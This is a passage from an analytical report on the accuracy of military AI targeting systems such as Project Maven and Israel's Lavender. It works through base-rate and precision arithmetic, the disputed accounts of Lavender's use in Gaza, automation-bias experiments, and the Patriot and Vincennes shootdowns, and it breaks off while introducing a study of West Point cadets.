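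Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project, that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The two statements may describe different places or versions, but they could both be true of a single algorithm. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software finds 80 of them, but also marks 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles while 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

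The war in Ukraine showed the limits of the training data. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the software "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks", Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. The Americans gathered more satellite images, pushed their contractors for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight on pictures of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. By May, according to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with 267 on its busiest day. That number doesn't measure accuracy, but the episode suggests that engineers can fix this kind of failure fairly quickly if someone notices it and can get new images.

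Conditions can also change in ways that more images of the target won't fix. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the project later collected a large set of data on Chinese ships so that small drone boats could recognise them. Spray on a boat's lens sometimes made the algorithm lose the vessel it was tracking. She also reported the military's argument that it could accept more risk at sea than in a city, because a miss at sea hits water rather than civilians. An error rate that a navy tolerates in empty ocean therefore doesn't show that the same software is safe to use over a town.

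No newer public test of Maven's recognition accuracy appears to exist, although the military has since used the system on a far larger scale. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from US Freedom of Information Act requests for years. In March 2026, a month into the war with Iran, Manson was still calling for concrete examples of where Maven's algorithms were and weren't reliable.

### Who looks like a fighter?

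Software can look for a tank by its shape, but no camera or phone record directly shows whether a person belongs to an armed group. Software that scores people must therefore use proxies such as age, sex, contacts and movement.

In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, object-recognition software classifies four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. The main character gets his score because 30 per cent of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras saw him near one of its bases three times. All of this could be true of a fighter, but also of a mechanic who lives near the base and went to school with many of the soldiers there. Because the case is fictional, it does not show how often real systems mistake such civilians for fighters.

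The hospital software used cost as a proxy for illness, and the proxy was less accurate for one group than for another. Targeting software has a similar problem when it uses contact with fighters as a proxy for membership in an armed group. The proxy is least accurate for people who cannot avoid such contact, including soldiers' relatives, shopkeepers and doctors in a garrison town. Age and sex can add to the errors. If most of the known fighters in the training data are young men, the model may give every young man a higher score and overlook a woman who fights. A man's age and sex do not make him a lawful target under the law of war, which protects civilians from attack unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities.

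War also changes ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model learned in quieter months that people who drive at night, switch phones and sleep at a different address each week are usually fighters. After a bombing campaign begins, displaced families do all of these things too.

Researchers have started to set out the legal consequences of bias. In February 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a workshop that it says included representatives of governments, the ICRC, Palantir and OpenAI. The resulting report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, covers both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems for targeting. It observes that states increasingly raise concerns about bias but rarely discuss them in depth. Defense Magazine's *AI in Defense*, summarising the study, gives two examples of the danger: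 software that systematically mistakes civilians for combatants, and software that overlooks protected people.

In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, a post on the ICRC's blog, SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo (2025) expect bias to appear in subtler and more complex ways than the policy debate suggests. They link it to the legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm and, above all, to take precautions before an attack. To take those precautions, officers need to see a model's results by group so that they know when to ask for more evidence. If they know that a model performs badly on rural men, for example, they can ask for more evidence before approving one as a target.

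These arguments are legal and conceptual rather than empirical. No army appears to have published an audit that breaks down a targeting system's errors by age, sex, ethnicity or district, and no outside body appears to have done one. To repeat the hospital study, researchers would need the scores, the inputs and a reliable record of who turned out to be a civilian. Armies keep the scores and inputs secret, and the record may not exist, because the person is dead after a strike and often nobody investigates who they were.

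### Human judgement is biased too

Supporters of military AI reply that people already make these mistakes. A member of the Maven team told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he witnessed in 2011, and said, "The machine can't be worse than a human." Another blamed Google employees' resistance to the project for a US drone strike that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. Maven played no part in that strike. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's involvement objected that people always say AI will save lives without saying how. Kraus, who reports all three remarks, thinks AI could save lives by spotting civilians whom people overlook, but finds its overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

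Human judgment can be flawed too. Officers can treat every young man as a threat, and the hospital's doctors barely improved on the biased scores they were given. But a machine can still do worse. In the only public comparison, human analysts scored 84 per cent and Maven about 60.

Acheson (2025), a campaigner, told a United Nations side event in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. That can happen, but the claim needs evidence, because the hospital study shows that it doesn't always happen. A model that predicted illness would have enrolled far more of the sicker Black patients than the doctors did.

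In a fair comparison, officers working alone and officers using the software would review the same cases, with realistic time limits and the same access to other intelligence. People outside the unit would have to establish the correct answers from evidence that neither set of officers had used. The researchers would then report wrong flags and misses separately for each group of people and each kind of terrain, because a better average could hide a worse result for one district.

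They would also need to consider the number of decisions, not just the error rate. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. If officers working alone selected 100 targets and got 10 per cent wrong, they would make 10 wrong selections. If officers using software selected 1,000 targets and got 5 per cent wrong, they would make 50, even though the error rate had halved.

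A biased model makes the same mistake at every headquarters that uses it, whereas a prejudiced analyst affects only their own files, and a colleague with different prejudices may disagree. But engineers who find the model's mistake can correct it everywhere at once. In tests by the hospital software's manufacturer, a new prediction target removed 84 per cent of the measured bias.

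## How many mistakes does a 90 per cent accurate targeting system make?

The number of mistakes an accuracy figure implies depends on the base rate, which here is the share of people who are fighters. When fighters are rare, a system that is usually right about each person can still produce a list of mostly civilians.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. These numbers are invented, not estimates for Gaza. A system scores everyone and flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 27,000 people. It also clears 90 per cent of the civilians but flags the other 10 per cent, or 97,000 people. The list has 124,000 names, and only about 22 per cent of them belong to fighters.

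The developer could truthfully call this system 90 per cent accurate, since it is right about 90 per cent of fighters, 90 per cent of civilians and 90 per cent of all adults. The figure for all adults is the least useful, because software that flagged nobody would be right about 97 per cent of them.

The list improves quickly as the system clears more civilians. In every row of the table, it still finds 27,000 fighters and misses 3,000.

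| Civilians correctly cleared | Civilians wrongly flagged | Names on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97,000 | 124,000 | 22% |
| 99% | 9,700 | 36,700 | 74% |
| 99.7% | about 2,900 | about 29,900 | about 90% |

The general formula is

PPV = *sp* / [*sp* + (1−*c*)(1−*p*)]

where PPV is the precision, *s* the share of fighters the system finds, *c* the share of civilians it clears and *p* the base rate. In the first row, *sp* is 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027 and the second term is 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097, so the precision is 0.027/0.124, or 22 per cent.

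The formula also shows how a properly run laboratory test can mislead a commander. Engineers often test a model on equal numbers of each kind of case. With 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the system in the first row would flag 450 fighters and 50 civilians, for a precision of 90 per cent. When the army applies the same software to the whole population, its precision falls to 22 per cent because fighters are 3 per cent of the cases instead of half.

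### Lower thresholds and wider definitions

An army that wants more targets can lower the score at which the system flags someone. Suppose the system that produced 36,700 names did so at a threshold of 70 out of 100, and that stricter thresholds would have given these results:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 12,000 |
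| 80 | 24,000 | 5,000 | 83% | 6,000 |
| 70 | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% | 3,000 |

The later additions are much less accurate than the averages for the whole list. Moving the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 7,700 names, of which 4,700, or 61 per cent, belong to civilians. Anyone who tested the list at a threshold of 90 and found it 90 per cent accurate would be badly wrong to expect the same accuracy from these additions.

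Widening the definition of a fighter can make a list look more accurate without changing any name on it. Suppose 5,000 of the 9,700 civilians on the longest list are police officers and rescue workers employed by the group's civil administration. If headquarters counts them as fighters, the measured precision rises from 74 to 87 per cent. If engineers then retrain the model with these people as examples of fighters, it will also flag other civilians whose phone records resemble those of a police officer or an ambulance driver.

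### The testimony about Lavender

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described a system that worked much like this. Abraham (2024) reports in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, that the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts. The officers are unnamed, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their claims.

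According to Abraham's sources, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the system generated 37,000 potential human targets at its peak, but that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. A broader definition, he said, brought in police and civil defence workers. On days when too few people scored highly enough, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because commanders were shouting for more targets. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers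 and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. He worried that this made the system more likely to select civilians with similar patterns of communication.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person, dozens of times a day, and checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. Officers assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, since the groups' military wings had no women. This check could remove women listed by mistake, but it could not identify a civilian man who had been wrongly listed.

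### The Israeli military's reply

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. The IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and complies with further Israeli restrictions, and require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

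In June 2024, the IDF (2024) published a longer explanation and pointed out that the media reports relied on unidentified sources. According to the summary in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military presented its data tools as a way to improve intelligence and reduce mistakes, and stressed that they do not generate orders for strikes.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military mostly described its rules while the officers described what they did, and soldiers under pressure do not always follow rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

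The accounts do conflict on whether the software predicts who is a militant, but on this point there is evidence from people other than the six officers. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The system he described was first used in May 2021. He did not name Lavender, and he emphasised that people take the final decisions. In December 2024, three people familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that it scored each person on how likely they were to be a militant. It is therefore fairly well established that Israel had such a model, but less certain how officers used its scores.

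### Were the reviews really 20 seconds long?

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Israel's systems, and its findings complicate the early reports. Many analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, and vetting took from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that before the war an officer needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one when the war began.

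In a footnote citing this investigation, Kahn and colleagues call the reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. But the Post's reporting also supports part of B.'s account. One soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person thought halving the checking was acceptable in war, but objected that "sometimes they cut all the work".

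Reviews probably varied a great deal between units and weeks. The figure of twenty seconds is one officer's estimate of his own review time, although later accounts present it more firmly. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak gives it as the maximum for every target.

The size of the list limits how thorough the reviews could have been. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, 1,850 hours at three minutes each, and 185,000 hours at five hours each. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. If all of them had worked twelve-hour shifts doing only five-hour reviews, they would have needed about 51 days. If officers checked most of the names during the first weeks, long reviews must have been rare.

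More recent testimony is more about the people who chose targets than about the software. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* (2026) summarises interviews that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published with former military and intelligence personnel. One said that reservists with no intelligence background joined the Targeting Directorate, and that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook became a target. That is a very wide definition of a fighter, and here people, rather than Lavender, seem to have applied it. No new measurement of Lavender's accuracy appears to have come out since 2024.

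### What did the 90 per cent measure?

If the officers' account of the test is right, the 90 per cent figure was probably the system's precision, meaning the share of people it flagged who were correctly identified. Abraham reports that staff drew the sample from people the system had selected, so the test could not measure errors among those it had not selected. If 10 per cent of all 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

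The 90 per cent figure cannot plausibly be the share of all Gaza's residents that the system classified correctly. Lavender reportedly rated almost all of the 2.3 million residents, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 230,000 wrong classifications. At most 37,000 of those could be people wrongly put on the list. The system would have to have missed at least 193,000 militants to account for the rest, which is far too many to be plausible.

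The 90 per cent figure could conceivably be the share of known militants that the system found. Developers can measure this easily by holding back some known militants from the training data and counting how many the model flags. Rehak says Lavender used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on confirmed cases and a large unlabelled remainder. Without confirmed civilians in the data, precision is much harder to measure. However, his description rests largely on journalism, and this reading of the figure does not fit Abraham's account of the sample.

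Even if the 90 per cent figure measured precision, it may not apply to the whole list, because the sample dates from about two weeks into the war and the army reportedly lowered the threshold and widened the definition at various times. The table shows how much the answer depends on such details, using invented assumptions in the middle column.

| What the 90 per cent measured | Further assumption | Wrong names among 37,000 |
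|---|---|---|
| Precision of the whole list | None | 3,700 |
| Affiliation with Hamas in any role | One in ten of the affiliated people had a purely civilian role | about 7,000 |
| Precision of an early, shorter list | The first 20,000 names were 90% right and the next 17,000 were 60% right | 8,800 |
| Share of militants found | Gaza had 30,000 militants | 10,000 |
| Share of militants found | Gaza had 20,000 militants | 19,000 |

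The second row matters because Abraham's article describes the test in two ways. He writes in one passage that the sample showed whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. The IDF told the Guardian that a person is a lawful target if they are a member of an organised armed group, "like the Hamas' military wing", or participate directly in hostilities.

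Sampling error adds a smaller uncertainty. If the sample contained 300 people and 270 of them were correctly identified, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the precision would run from about 87 to 93 per cent. On a list of 37,000, that would mean between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names.

Some mistakes would not show up in such a test. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. A check of the militant's file could confirm that he belonged to Hamas while somebody else was carrying the phone. Abraham also reports cases in which the target was not in the house when the bomb fell.

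The 3,700 is also not a death toll. No public count shows how many of the 37,000 people the army went on to attack. The figure also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people the system had identified correctly. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF's statement about individual assessments contradicts this.

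The Post describes how one unit estimated how many people were at home when it planned to bomb about 50 buildings. Software counted the phones connecting to a nearby mobile mast and divided that number by the district's estimated population. A commander could then decide whether to bomb any building with an estimated occupancy of 25 per cent or less. A block with 40 residents could have ten people at home and still fall within that limit. The method also missed small children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat.

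### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders cannot answer these questions with the information now available. RUSI concluded in 2024 that nobody could fully judge the reports about Lavender unless the IDF gave access to its systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but that finding does not include an error rate. The problem extends beyond Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, warns that armies are adopting AI faster than they test and validate it.

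An army has good reason to keep a model's inputs secret, since fighters who knew them could change their behaviour. Publishing error rates would reveal much less. For those rates to be meaningful, the developer would also have to state how many people the system scored, how many it flagged, and which threshold and definition of a fighter applied on which dates.

To measure precision, analysts who cannot see the scores should judge a random sample of flagged people. The developer should also report how many cases the analysts could not decide. If the analysts confirm 255 out of 300 people as fighters, rule out 15 and cannot decide about 30, the precision is 94 per cent if the developer leaves out the undecided cases and 85 per cent if it counts them as errors.

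Estimating how many fighters the system misses requires a separate, large sample of people it did not flag. In the invented population, the system that flagged 36,700 people missed 3,000 fighters among the other 963,300 adults. A random sample of 1,000 of those adults would contain about three missed fighters, too few for a reliable estimate. The developer could sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed fighters are probably more common, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

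The public would also need to know how many names the human reviewers rejected. If 10 per cent of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject 1 per cent of the list, they let through at least nine-tenths of the wrong names.

Ground truth, the evidence used to decide who really was a fighter, is the hardest thing to document. If analysts confirm a name using the same intelligence that produced its score, the test is as circular as the database check before the Belgrade bombing. Results from after a strike can be just as misleading. According to *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* (2026), from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, +972 has reported that the military records as terrorists all those who were flagged and killed. This account is second-hand and openly hostile, but if the claim is true, every such death would count as a success for the software.

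Captured Hamas files would not be fully independent evidence either, because being named in them could raise a person's Lavender score, according to the Post. Investigators would need other evidence, such as employment records and interviews with neighbours, for a random sample of everyone on the list, including people the army never attacked.

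## Why do people accept wrong recommendations?

A reviewer with 20 seconds for each name will miss errors for lack of time. But people also accept wrong recommendations even when a glance at the screen would show them the correct answer. Psychologists measured this in the 1990s with students using simulated flight controls.

### The flight-simulator experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. These events occurred 100 times over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

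Half the students had a computer aid that alerted them to the events and gave instructions for responding. It handled 88 events correctly. It gave no alert for six others, and for the remaining six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
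|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 with no alert | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. These omission errors were less common than commission errors, in which students followed the aid's wrong instructions. Students followed about 65 per cent of these instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

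Students with the aid scored about five points higher over all 100 events, although *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that the students without it did better. The paper's claim is true of the 12 events the aid got wrong, on which students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses. They gave about 11 more on the 88 ordinary events. The comparison is slightly uneven because, for the six unannounced events, the researchers counted any button press, even the wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed.

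The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they thought it had announced 81 per cent of events, when it had announced 94 per cent. They knew it could fail and still didn't check the gauges.

### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people's attention is on other tasks. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and complacency, which most researchers had until then studied separately. Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. They found that it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with monitoring for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. They argued that automation bias depends on similar shifts of attention.

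An officer who approves targets while answering a radio and following a convoy on another screen will tend to neglect whichever task has caused the least trouble. If the target software has been right all week, the officer will tend to neglect checking its labels. This is sensible while the labels are right, but it means the officer may miss a wrong one. Attention may not explain everything, though. If the aid in Skitka's experiment had simply freed students to concentrate on the joystick, they should have followed the circle more accurately than students without it, but they did not.

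A recommendation also changes the question a person tries to answer. An officer looking at an unlabelled photograph has to work out what the building is. If the building is already labelled "communications post" on his screen, he may only check whether anything looks wrong with that label, and the aerial on the roof then seems to confirm it.

People may not realise this has happened. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that they often "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. An officer who says he checked the photograph for military vehicles may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

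People can also feel that responsibility has passed to the machine. Skitka asked the students whether the aid had let them off-load responsibility. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Adding a second person did not help in another of Skitka's experiments. In it, 48 students worked alone with the aid and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as those working alone. The second student had to do 75 multiplication problems as well as help watch the instruments. The result therefore applies best to a colleague who has other work, and less to one whose only job is to check.

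Telling people they are accountable may not help much either, as it had no significant effect on the airline pilots' performance. Pilots who already felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found this only when they looked back through the results. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

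At a headquarters, disagreeing with the software also takes effort. The officer can approve a target with one click, but to reject it he may have to call an analyst, order a new image and explain the delay to a commander. He may have only a feeling that something is wrong to set against the software's score of 0.83. These obstacles probably make automation bias worse, but they can't be its only cause, because the students could check a gauge with very little effort and had no commander to answer to.

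Kahn and colleagues suggest three reasons why military officers might be especially prone to automation bias. They work under pressure to decide quickly, they may know their own limits on a fast-moving battlefield, and many have little technical training in AI. But military education could also make officers more careful, and the researchers tested both predictions on cadets.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article for healthcare staff, reports that researchers now think people's bias towards accepting a system's recommendations depends on how reliable they believe that particular system to be, based on their experience of it, rather than on a general tendency to trust machines. People who are confident in their own decisions are less susceptible.

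The 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is too strong if it means that training has no effect. When Skitka's team explained omission and commission errors to students beforehand, the students still followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, but that was fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce omission errors.

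### The reliability paradox

People tend to catch a smaller share of a system's errors when the system is nearly always right. Suppose an officer checks 50 labels a day. If one label in ten is wrong, he finds about five errors a day, so he can see why checking matters. If one in 1,000 is wrong, he can expect one every 20 working days. Nearly all his checks will seem like wasted effort, and he will have little practice at recognising mistakes.

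In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to monitor an automated system while steering a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel. Volunteers whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods caught 82 per cent of its failures, while those whose system had constant reliability caught only 33 per cent. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers caught failures efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied.

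Later studies suggest the same. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but the comparison does not quite prove this, because the two kinds of automation differed in consistency as well as average accuracy. People may become less watchful because a system is accurate, predictable, or both.

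Skitka's students provide weaker evidence. Those who thought the aid had a higher error rate followed fewer of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka describes the opposite relationship in one passage, but the figures in her table are negative. The correlation does not show which came first, since students who caught more errors would naturally estimate a higher error rate.

The first failure after a long run of correct advice is especially dangerous. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues designed an experiment around it, because by then people habitually rely on a system they have only seen working. An average error rate over many months could hide a much higher rate on the day the software first fails.

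More accurate software can improve decisions even if officers catch a smaller share of its errors, but only up to a point. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and officers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so that 2 per cent of all cases end in a wrong decision. A better system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. If officers catch 70 per cent of its errors, 1.5 per cent of cases end in a wrong decision. If they catch only 40 per cent, the figure is 3 per cent, which is worse than with the less accurate system. The break-even point is 60 per cent. An army therefore needs to measure the share of errors its officers catch, because the software's accuracy alone does not show whether decisions will improve.

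### When following the system is reasonable

People who follow a good policy for using recommendations will still accept some wrong ones. Suppose an officer has to classify 1,000 buildings as military or civilian. The software classifies 950 correctly, while the officer, working alone from the same photographs, would classify 800 correctly. Their errors are independent, so the officer is equally likely to be right whether or not the software is.

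The officer and the software will then disagree about 230 buildings. The software is right about 190 of these and the officer about 40. Both give the same wrong answer about another ten, so nothing alerts the officer to those mistakes.

If he has no other evidence, he should accept the software's label even when he disagrees, because it is right in 83 per cent of the disagreements. He will accept 50 wrong labels, but his own judgement would produce 200 errors. Someone who looked only at the 50 could accuse him of automation bias even though he had chosen the best policy available.

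The best policy changes if he can get better evidence, for example by ordering a new image that always settles the question and takes ten minutes to examine.

| Policy | Wrong decisions | Time spent on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Follow his own judgement | 200 | None |
| Accept every label | 50 | None |
| Order an image whenever he disagrees with the label | 10 | About 38 hours |
| Order an image for every building | 0 | About 167 hours |

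Checking only the disagreements prevents 40 errors and takes less than an hour per error prevented. That would be little time to spend if each error could lead to a strike on a clinic, but perhaps too much if the software were sorting photographs for an archive.

Automation bias would reduce the number of disagreements. If the officer sees the label first and stops forming his own view, he might disagree with it only 30 times instead of 230. He would then order few images and miss errors that he could have caught. A fair test for bias is therefore whether a person ignored evidence that was worth checking. Skitka's students were biased by this test, because the gauges were always right and on the same screen. They still did better with the aid than without it, and could have improved further by treating its messages as a reminder to look at the gauges.

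The example depends heavily on the assumption of independent errors. A shared-source error would give the officer no disagreement to investigate.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent a radio signal to identify the aircraft but received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

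The system's criteria for recognising such missiles covered types from around the world, but the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had covered too little about spotting false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

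In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot react fast enough. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, almost half the number of real attacks.

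The Tornado's destruction was a commission error, but it is less clear that the battery crew showed automation bias. They had little independent evidence to consult and very little time. Much of the over-reliance came from others' earlier decisions about classification criteria, training and the deployment of the battery without its communications equipment.

### What the crew of the Vincennes could see

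On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing the roughly 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired seven minutes after first detecting it.

Kahn and colleagues present the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected the ship's Aegis combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The US Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support that account. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify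 an aircraft's type, and that this was still a matter for human judgement.

The system had accurate measurements that should have made the crew doubt that the aircraft was attacking. But it spread the information over several displays, one of which was misleading.

| Source | Information about the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Aegis data, available on individual consoles | A steady climb and an identification code of the kind that civilian aircraft use |
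| A separate identification readout | Briefly, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Large shared screens | Position, course, speed and the label "F-14", which an operator had added, but no altitude |
| Spoken reports in the last minute | An F-14 that was descending and gaining speed |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the separate readout did not follow it automatically and kept picking up signals from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The operator reported an F-14, and others adopted the label. This part of the case looks more like automation bias than aversion, because the crew relied on a machine reading that nobody had properly matched to the aircraft.

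Military aircraft could transmit the same type of civilian code, and Iranian ones had done so, so the code did not prove that the aircraft was harmless. The altitude was stronger evidence. The recorded data show that the airliner climbed throughout its flight and was at about 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship. But a member of the crew repeatedly called out that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the console in front of him. He later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

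Navy medical experts called this "scenario fulfilment". Once the crew member was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted new information to fit. Airline pilots in Mosier's study similarly remembered cues that were not there. Several of the Vincennes crew also recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the missile launch, when the airliner was some 5,000 feet higher. It had climbed through 7,800 feet earlier, and fell through that altitude again after the missiles hit it.

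Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it had determined the decision to fire, because the captain had only a few minutes to act and an unidentified aircraft was still approaching without answering warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system.

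The military was investigating itself, so its conclusions about blame deserve some caution. Its account of the displays is more convincing because it rests on the ship's data tapes and contradicts the crew's testimony. Evidence from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, confirmed the climb and the civilian code. Two of the frigate's crew remembered identifying the aircraft as a civilian flight and telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship.

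## How often do trained professionals follow wrong advice?

The Vincennes and Patriot incidents are single cases, and Skitka's volunteers were students. More recent experiments have tested military cadets, physicians and pathologists. Published rates of following wrong advice in these experiments range from 0.2 to 77.5 per cent, and both extremes come from the same trial. The range is so wide mainly because researchers count different things.

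### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed how to tell them apart by the taper of the wing, the wing tips and the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each cadet completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

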